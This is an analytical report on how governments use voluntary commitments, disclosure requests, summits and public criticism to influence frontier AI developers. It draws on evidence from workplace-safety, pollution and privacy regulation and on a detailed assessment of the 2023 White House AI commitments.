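# How governments influence frontier AI developers through information and convening, without statutory power

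## The tools, and what would count as evidence that they work

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Governments often try to influence these companies without passing a law or legally compelling them. They use information-based tools, which work by producing, requesting or publicising information, and convening, which means bringing companies or states together at a meeting to obtain agreement or promises. Both became common in 2023, and governments still relied on them in late 2026.

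Governments repeatedly use five tools. A public commitment, also called a voluntary commitment, is a promise that a company makes publicly at a government's request, and breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the best-known case, in which seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft, among other things. A disclosure request asks a company to publish or hand over information. For example, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In a published evaluation, a government body tests a model itself and releases the results, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did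 in September 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Summits bring ministers and company executives together, usually with a text to sign. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that at the Seoul summit of May 2024 the major American developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks, published policies stating what dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The remaining tool is public criticism of a named company. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promise. In practice the tools overlap, since companies often make their promises at summits and critics can then cite those promises.

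### How information could move a developer

Publishing a fact about a company has an effect only if someone whose decisions matter to the company reacts, most obviously its customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The warning is weak evidence of how much harm criticism alone would do, because companies list many possible harms in such documents and the Pentagon had also formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

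Press coverage has led technology companies to change narrower practices. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) notes that Apple apologised and adopted an opt-in system for human review of Siri recordings after the Guardian revealed that contractors were listening to them. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing staff from disparaging it after an investigation by Vox. Both changes were probably a small burden compared with the embarrassment.

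Investors may fear a scandal too, but they can also press developers to weaken safety commitments. Gallagher cites an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the people who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety promises that impede returns. Employees can resign, object or report what they see. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 staff, to accept anonymous reports that it has broken the policy, and to impose no non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

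Safety measures take time and money, so a developer's willingness to adopt them depends partly on what its rivals do. Anthropic separates the steps it plans to take regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. It promises to hold back a highly capable model until its protections match those of its competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that it has contained catastrophic risk. A government could supply that evidence by publishing reliable information about every developer. The same information could also reveal that one of them was cutting corners on safety, in which case the promise would not apply.

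A company may also comply to prevent a law or to shape it. The voluntary accord that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026 included the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (reported by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Developers have to guess which reading is right and how much a law would demand. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

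The last channel is liability for false statements, which can apply even when the statements are voluntary. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites actions by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, against the companies DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about AI. A general pledge to advance safety research would be much harder to prove false than those claims, which were made to sell a product.

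### A model of compliance

The following inequality is this report's own device for keeping these channels in view together. A developer complies with a request when

C < q × (R + p × S)

Here C is the developer's cost of complying, q is the chance that somebody notices a breach, R is the resulting loss of reputation, p is the chance that the government then compels the developer, and S is what that compulsion would cost it. Customers, investors and employees influence the developer mainly through R. Expected legislation and liability influence it through p and S, which together make up the threat of compulsion, meaning the developer's expectation that refusal will bring a law, an order or an investigation. Rivals influence it mainly through C, because a delay costs more when competitors do not delay.

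Suppose a government asks for an outside safety test that would cost a developer $10 million in fees and lost time. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody would notice if it skipped the test. If somebody did, it expects that it would lose $8 million in reputation and face a 30% chance of compulsion, which would cost $60 million. The expected cost of skipping the test is 0.5 × (8 + 0.3 × 60), or $13 million, which is more than the test costs, so the developer takes the test. The table varies q and p and holds everything else fixed.

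| Situation | q | p | Expected cost of a breach | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.3 | $13 million | Yes |
| Hardly anyone can check | 0.05 | 0.3 | $1.3 million | No |
| Compulsion is very unlikely | 0.5 | 0.02 | $4.6 million | No |
| Detection is certain, compulsion impossible | 1 | 0 | $8 million | No |

Even a severe penalty hardly matters when q is near zero. When p is near zero, the developer's only reason to comply is its reputation, and in this example the reputational loss is too small to make it comply even with perfect monitoring. If q is one half, the developer complies only if it believes p is above 20%.

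Developers have some control over q, because they usually run the tests and interpret the results. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing a threshold could force a slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls. Still, outsiders would struggle to see a breach that took the form of a lenient judgement inside a company.

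Detection also has to be accurate. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI product, and some of them follow a news outlet that correctly tells safe developers from unsafe ones with probability a. A developer gains b when a user adopts its product and pays c extra to make the product safe. Against users who follow the outlet, a safe developer earns ab − c on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − a)b, so safety is more profitable only if (2a − 1)b > c. That holds at a = 0.9 if safety costs less than 80% of b, but never at a = 0.5, when the outlet is no better than chance. Safe behaviour also collapsed in the simulations when good information cost users too much. Because the populations are artificial, the results describe a mechanism but don't measure its strength among real developers.

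A related model, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), treats media outlets as players with their own interests. In the model, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development rose when outlets gained little from being right and lost little from being wrong. Regulators also stopped investing in their own checks where the media could investigate developers correctly, so a higher q, in the terms used above, may bring a lower p.

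Economists who study pollution have examined p more closely. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that negotiates with a regulator under the threat of legislation. The polluter generally agreed to clean up more when legislation was more likely. With several polluters, each has a reason to free-ride on the others' efforts, which makes an agreement less likely. AI developers would face the same problem. A company should count only how much its own refusal raises the chance of compulsion, and for one signatory among fifteen that may be very little.

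Nor does p stay put while companies make promises. In a model by Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the firm moves first and cuts pollution by some amount r without anyone asking. The regulator then decides how hard to push for a law. Pushing until the law has probability p costs the regulator γ(p), and each further increase in p costs more than the one before. If society's welfare is U* with the law and U(r) without it, the regulator pushes up to the point where

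γ′(p) = U* − U(r)

that is, where a little more effort costs as much as it is expected to gain. A larger r raises U(r), so there is less to gain from the law, and p falls. Whether the public loses depends on what comes next. If the regulator goes on to negotiate a voluntary agreement, it does so with a weaker threat behind it, and welfare is lower than if the firm had done nothing at first. If the regulator can only legislate, the firm's early effort raises welfare. An early, modest promise from AI developers could plausibly have either effect.

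The inequality assumes that compulsion always hurts a developer, which is doubtful. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. For a company that wants rules to bind its rivals, S may be small or even negative. The threat of a general law would then have little influence on that company, though the threat of an order aimed at it alone might still influence it.

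### Compliance, changed behaviour and reduced risk

A company can keep a promise without changing what it was already doing, and even if it does change, the change may not reduce risk, so a kept promise alone does not show that a tool worked.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but argued that this is often because states write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. AI companies can choose their promises in the same way. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies that eventually signed the White House commitments an average score of only 53% overall. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, however, and Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards such reporting.

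The counterfactual is what a developer would have done had the government not acted. Suppose ten companies sign a pledge to publish a safety policy and seven do so, a compliance rate of 70%. If five of the seven would have published anyway, the pledge changed the behaviour of only two companies, which is 20% of the signatories, or 40% of the five that would not otherwise have published. This count can also understate the pledge's effect, because the pledge may have led the five that would have published anyway to publish sooner or to publish something better.

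Nobody can observe what developers would have done without government influence, but the order of events can rule out some causes. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research organisation introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Anthropic published that first policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. But the White House had obtained its own commitments two months before the policy appeared, so even this case is not free of government influence. Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not is less reliable, because the ones that sign may be the ones that already comply. Researchers have found it easier to measure the effects of disclosure in industries where hundreds of firms face the same rule.

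For frontier AI, good evidence would include a dated record of what a company did before the request, and a later change that similar companies outside the request did not make. Stronger evidence would be a burdensome step that the company had previously refused to take. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing commitments, partly to show whether the commitments changed their behavior.

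A developer can make a real change and still leave the danger about the same. xAI said in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The second model met the threshold, but we would need other evidence to show that a model just under 50% is much safer than one just over it.

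### The case for voluntary measures and the case against

The usual argument for voluntary commitments is speed. BBB National Programs, which has an interest because it advocates industry self-regulation, observes that new capabilities emerge faster than agencies can write rules. Wang and colleagues add that commitments are flexible, since companies can try different ways of meeting them and can aim at something other than minimising legal risk. Gallagher, in an otherwise critical article, concedes that developers know their systems best. Commitments can also apply across borders more easily than statutes. METR's list of twelve developers with safety frameworks includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, though no Chinese company.

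Fleckinger and Glachant make a less familiar argument for voluntary agreements, which is that a regulator that asks the legislature for a law may not get one. An agreement achieves a smaller improvement than the ideal law would, but the improvement is certain, and the regulator avoids the effort of pushing a bill. However, their base model assumes that the firm complies once it has agreed, and much of the case against voluntary measures is that firms may not.

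Wang and colleagues point out that companies can decline to take part, or sign and then implement only some of what they signed. They can also implement commitments in ways that outsiders cannot verify, since voluntary schemes often have no mechanism for monitoring. Vague wording makes this easier. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity capability. It acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework, whose wording it called ambiguous. Two outside critics disagreed, and Gallagher notes that no independent body existed to decide the matter before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues more generally that developers design the commitments, choose the criteria, judge their own performance and revise the terms alone.

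The objection about appearances is serious. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. If legislators believe the illusion, p falls and the company gets relief from regulation just by issuing a press release.

The strength of these objections depends a good deal on what happens to a company that breaks its commitments. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between developers and finds that punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm through over-regulation. Letting developers choose whether to pledge, and punishing only those who break their pledge, led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario the study considered. The punishment could come from an institution or from other developers, but the result depends on it,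 and voluntary commitments usually carry no penalty.

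## Disclosure and public shaming in other industries

Governments have used publicity and voluntary programmes to influence factories, chemical plants and websites for decades, and in some cases good records show what hundreds of firms did before and after. The results differ widely. Publicity about one unsafe workplace led nearby workplaces to improve greatly, while members of the chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme seem to have improved no faster than firms outside it.

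### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace-safety law, but inspectors reach fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA adopted a national policy of issuing press releases about facilities that received large fines. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured how other firms responded.

OSHA deliberately publicised the worst firms, so comparing them with the rest would mislead. The agency had told its regional offices to issue a press release when a fine reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and it kept this cutoff from the public. A facility fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000. Johnson therefore compared the neighbours of facilities just below the cutoff with the neighbours of facilities just above it, using the violations that inspectors found at those neighbours over the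 next three years. Neighbours were facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometres, where people were likely to read the same local news.

Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near facilities just above the cutoff. OSHA applied its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If nothing else changes at the cutoff, an actual press release reduced violations per inspection by 0.40 divided by 0.24, or about 1.7, a 73% drop from the average of 2.3. Johnson repeated the calculation for wider areas.

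| Distance from the fined facility | Fewer violations above the cutoff | Rise in chance of a press release | Implied effect of a press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 0.40 | 24 points | 1.68 fewer |
| Within 10 km | 0.26 | 30 points | 0.84 fewer |
| Within 25 km | 0.30 | 37 points | 0.81 fewer |
| Within 50 km | 0.24 | 36 points | 0.66 fewer |

In the published paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier version (Johnson 2017) put the number at 40 or more, counting only facilities within 5 kilometres. Both figures are uncertain because the margin of error around the 1.68 estimate runs from roughly 0.4 to 2.9. The direction of the effect is more certain, because Johnson found no effect at invented cutoffs or on nearby facilities in other sectors. He also found about 47% fewer inspections prompted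 by a death or multiple hospitalisations near facilities just above the real cutoff, so the improvement was not confined to paperwork.

Within 10 kilometres, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations in counties with many unionised workplaces and made practically no difference in counties with few. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers a reason to demand safer conditions, and strong unions help them get them.

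A rival explanation is that managers learned which rules OSHA was enforcing. If so, the kinds of violation described in the press release should have fallen most. Violations of those kinds and all other violations each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which Johnson takes as evidence against this explanation. However, the described kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25% and the others by about 15%, and managers may well have also learned something about enforcement.

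The evidence about the publicised firms themselves is weaker. Firms fined just above the cutoff had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than firms fined just below it, but the sample contained only 468 inspections. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident.

OSHA also had legal standards, inspectors and the power to fine. Its press releases added public shame to a legal penalty, so we cannot infer from Johnson's results how much the same press releases would achieve if they came from an agency without these powers.

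### Publishing toxic emissions, and asking firms to cut them

The Toxic Release Inventory is a public database of the chemicals that American factories release. Congress ordered it after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Plants with ten or more full-time staff must report if they process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000 pounds. The law that created the inventory did not limit emissions, so the inventory is close to a test of disclosure alone, although the disclosure was compulsory.

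James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first released the data in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. State governments also noticed the rankings. Ohio, which ranked among the top emitters, started a voluntary reduction programme partly to move down the list.

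This is good evidence that standard, comparable numbers can influence investors and managers, but weaker evidence about total pollution. Every large plant had to report, so researchers have no similar group of plants exempt from the inventory to compare them with, and other environmental rules tightened over the same years. Companies also estimate their own emissions, and a plant that drops just below the reporting threshold disappears from the data.

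In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) built a voluntary programme, 33/50, on the inventory. Companies pledged to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Innes and Sam (2008) report that over 1,200 firms joined. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, participants could choose which of the chemicals to cut and how, and joining did not change their legal duties.

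The EPA measured progress from 1988 (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016), so a company that had cut its releases in 1989, two years before the EPA asked companies to take part, could count that cut towards its pledge.

Researchers still disagree about how much the programme reduced pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite two studies, one by Khanna and Damon and one by Bi and Khanna, that found voluntary pollution programmes of this kind quite effective, and three that found them ineffective at best. The effect is hard to measure largely because firms chose whether to join. As with AI pledges, firms already planning to improve may have been the most likely to join. But firms may also have joined because they were struggling to cut emissions, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

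Innes and Sam found evidence that firms made the pledges partly because they expected regulators to scrutinise them less, and that regulators did relax their scrutiny in exchange for lower pollution. If that is right, the EPA got these reductions by offering lighter scrutiny, and a government body that does not inspect AI developers cannot make them the same offer.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies needed to repair their reputation after the Bhopal disaster. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained over 100 management practices but no emission limits. For example, they called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. Members assessed themselves, and each company's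 chief executive signed the assessment. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, at any time. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and sector. Firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Membership could hide a firm's poor performance, since outsiders found it hard to tell members apart.

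After 1990, firms outside the programme increased their yearly rate of emission reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. If so, it did some good, but not in the way it advertised. They were cautious about saying that membership made firms worse. When they compared firms with their own records before joining or after leaving, the effect on relative performance was no longer statistically significant, but few firms had changed status.

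The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the ten years. We know the programme was not a success only because we have data on non-members, since members' progress alone would probably have made it look like one.

Later work tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and used facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might give Dow Chemical a reason to join without directly changing emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana, so a difference in Louisiana is more likely to come from membership. They estimated that members' plants polluted 15.9% more than comparable non-member plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*,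 found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size and, in several specifications, an increase of 7–9%. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found a benefit.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, as many critics had asked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. These results cast doubt on the view that voluntary programmes mainly need better auditing. One likely reason is that an auditor can only check what the code asks for. If the code asks for a waste-reduction plan, a company with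 a plan passes regardless of how much it emits.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, found that even the original programme reduced accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, so members perhaps had a private reason to use advice about safety but not advice about emissions.

Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to the others after the industry created its self-regulatory body. A voluntary programme can evidently relieve the pressure on an industry without reducing the pollution that caused it.

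### Privacy notices on websites

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed websites over several years while deciding whether they could regulate themselves. In 1998 it examined over 1,400 sites and reported that only 14% of the 674 in its general commercial sample gave any notice of how they collected personal information. Four months after that report, as the FTC later told Congress, legislators passed a law protecting children's privacy online. Websites had good reason to think that a wider law might follow.

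A 1999 survey found that privacy notices had spread quickly. But only 10% of sites had notices that even touched on all four of the principles the FTC was checking for: telling people what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping the data secure (FTC, 2000). A majority of commissioners still recommended giving self-regulation more time.

By 2000, 97% of randomly selected sites collected data that could identify a person. WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law*, a law firm's account of the survey, reports that 62% of those sites posted a privacy policy, but only 20% had policies covering all four principles. The samples and definitions changed between surveys, so the exact rate of improvement is unclear.

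Commissioner Thomas Leary warned in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that more notices might do harm, because the mere mention of privacy could lead visitors to assume that a site protected them well. The Commission acknowledged "some real progress" but asked Congress for a law. Swindle (2000) dissented in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of course unwarranted. Congress did not pass the general law that the majority wanted.

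The FTC had a usable standard and thousands of sites to compare, and its surveys probably encouraged companies to post some kind of policy. But it lacked an audience that could act on the information. Visitors could see that a policy existed, but few would read it closely and hardly anyone could check whether the company followed it. Companies started by posting policies, which was the part visitors could see. The same could easily happen with AI if governments count how many developers publish safety documents without examining their contents.

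### Self-regulation under the threat of legislation

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "the shadow of hierarchy" to describe negotiations in which the state keeps the power to impose a result. As in Segerson and Miceli's model of a polluter, companies agree to more when they expect something worse if talks fail. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied the idea to the European plastics and paper industries in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), and found that the threat of legislation was an important reason companies regulated themselves. In the compliance model set out earlier, this is the claim that p and S matter more than R.

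In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should begin with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally closure if a company does not cooperate. The regulator will seldom need the harshest measures, but persuasion works better because both sides know those measures are available.

Nuclear power is the usual success story. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who discuss his work, point to the backing of the official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the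 commission ordered a shutdown. The trade association behind Responsible Care had no comparable regulator to turn to.

Even so, the nuclear case does not isolate the effect of the threat. There were few companies, and regulation had already reduced competition between them, so a firm that spent money on safety had less reason to fear losing business. The wider evidence has a similar weakness. It consists largely of case studies, and legislators tend to threaten industries where the public is already angry, so companies may be responding to the anger rather than the threat. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which presents King's research, leaves room for this explanation. It says effective programmes rely on impartial checks, together with either threatened regulation or pressure from non-governmental organisations.

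The threat of stricter rules also has to be believable. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) observe that policymaking in Japan and Europe lets agencies use this threat to encourage voluntary programmes. An agency is less able to do so if its legislature rarely passes the laws it requests. Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse, in *Governance without a State* (2010), describe how the governments least able to make and enforce rules most need voluntary cooperation but are also least able to get it.

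### Differences that limit the comparison with AI

The most obvious difference is that frontier AI has far fewer firms. Johnson's main estimate drew on 9,761 inspections, whereas METR's list of AI developers with safety frameworks had twelve entries. With so few companies, one unusual decision can change the result. Frontier AI also closely fits a pattern that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe in concentrated industries, where nearly every firm tends to join a voluntary programme at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare with the members.

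Having few firms could still make the tools work better. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than their share. Each company can also watch its rivals more easily. A press release about a construction site mostly reached people nearby, while every frontier developer would hear about an official rebuke of another.

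Measurement is a harder problem. Pounds of a chemical, weighted by toxicity, measure harm imperfectly, but a regulator can use them to rank thousands of plants on one scale. No agreed equivalent exists for the danger of an AI model. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warned that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many other industries. Without a common measure of danger, a government is more likely to count documents, as the FTC could have done with privacy notices.

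A pound of a chemical such as benzene is also equally toxic from year to year, so the EPA could set a baseline in 1988 and still use it in 1995. But a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a developer can pass the same test twice while the risk from its products rises. A test can also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes one model from another.

Finally, many of the frontier AI harms that worry governments may not have happened yet. In workplace safety, workers can see a missing guardrail, and inspectors can count the injuries that follow. King and Lenox judged chemical firms by their routine emissions rather than their accidents, because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. There is no accident record for a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody has yet shown which routine measurements would predict one. A developer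 that a government criticises can therefore reply that nothing has gone wrong, and its customers and investors will have little evidence with which to judge the reply.

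## The 2023 White House commitments

The White House obtained the first major set of safety promises from leading AI developers in the summer of 2023. President Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that May. On 21 July, these four companies, together with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Elon Musk's company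 xAI never publicly signed, and FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked it to (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

The administration openly wanted legislation. In July it called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and by September it was drafting an executive order. The Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, planned to introduce a bill. Companies therefore had some reason to expect binding rules, but it is hard to tell how much this worried the first seven. Several technology executives were asking for regulation, and some smaller competitors feared that costly rules would help OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

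### What the companies promised

The eight commitments, in shortened form, were to:

1. test models for dangerous abilities and social harms, using both staff and outside experts. Developers call this red-teaming.
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments, and establish or join a forum for doing so.
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and disloyal staff. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.
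4. reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, for example through a "bug bounty" that pays for each valid report.
5. develop watermarks or similar ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of major new models.
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

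Some of these promises are much firmer than others. It is easy to check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but almost any effort counts as working toward sharing information. Most AI companies would do the eighth, developing AI to help address society's greatest challenges, for profit anyway. Only the sixth, on public reporting, clearly obliged companies to show the public what they had done. The Associated Press noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

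Where the July text mentioned particular models, it also limited the commitments to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 without having promised to red-team it. It was unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release. If it meant July 2023, the commitments covered most of the leading models of 2024, but if it meant the release date, they covered only models more powerful than any already available.

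The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Most of the companies that joined in September were well behind the frontier, so that scope would have committed them to very little. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some capability scale and a smaller company's best scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 75, only the September scope covers it. If the leader releases a cheaper model that scores 90, neither scope covers it, even though it is more capable than anything the smaller company has.

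The White House loosened some of the duties as it widened the scope. Signatories now had to give dangers such as biological weapons significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and each company could judge that relevance for itself. The new text also made information sharing subject to companies' contractual obligations.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

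Wang and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of whether companies kept these promises. They first turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. For instance, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

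The researchers then gathered what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, including technical reports, safety policies and blog posts, and used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for documents they had missed. They left out leaks, news stories and outside analyses. If an indicator concerned a particular system, they judged the company on its flagship model.

Assessing 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two of the four researchers each made every judgement independently and recorded a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four settled the remaining 117 by discussion.

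Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, which is a little generous. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The actual rate was roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the vagueness of the commitments. If two careful readers often disagree about whether a company has kept a commitment, a critic will struggle to prove that it has not.

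OpenAI ranked first with 25 of 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple ranked last with four (13.3%). The mean was 53.3% in the final paper's results, 54% in its abstract and 52% in an earlier version. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The table shows the mean for each commitment.

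| Commitment | Number of indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewarding outside reports of weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The final paper contains two figures for model weight security, 22.9% and 16.7%, which differ because of three points awarded to Palantir. The detailed score table in the Wang and colleagues preprint gives Palantir all three points for weight security, but the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. The companies earned 11 of the 48 available points (three per company) if Palantir's are counted, and 8 if they are not. Removing Palantir's points lowers its overall score from 46.7% to 36.7% but barely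 changes the overall mean. The companies did badly on weight security under either figure.

The 92% for watermarking is far more misleading. Only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce images or audio. The other eight had nothing to watermark, but Wang and colleagues gave them all four watermarking points. Four points out of 30 are worth 13.3 percentage points, so a company that made no such models and did nothing else would have tied with Apple, which did make them and earned none of the four. Without the automatic points, Inflection's score falls from 36.7% (11 of 30) to 26.9% (7 of 26), while Anthropic's falls only from 80.0% to 76.9%. The automatic points therefore make the gap between strong and weak companies look smaller than it was.

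Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and weight security for only three, so a thorough report on a new model could raise a company's total score more than excellent protection against theft.

### Why silence counted as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, even though a company might have kept the promise privately. They defend this rule on the grounds that the companies had made prominent public promises and said they supported transparency. The rule also let any company earn a point by publishing what it did. But apart from public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence, and a company may have a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights.

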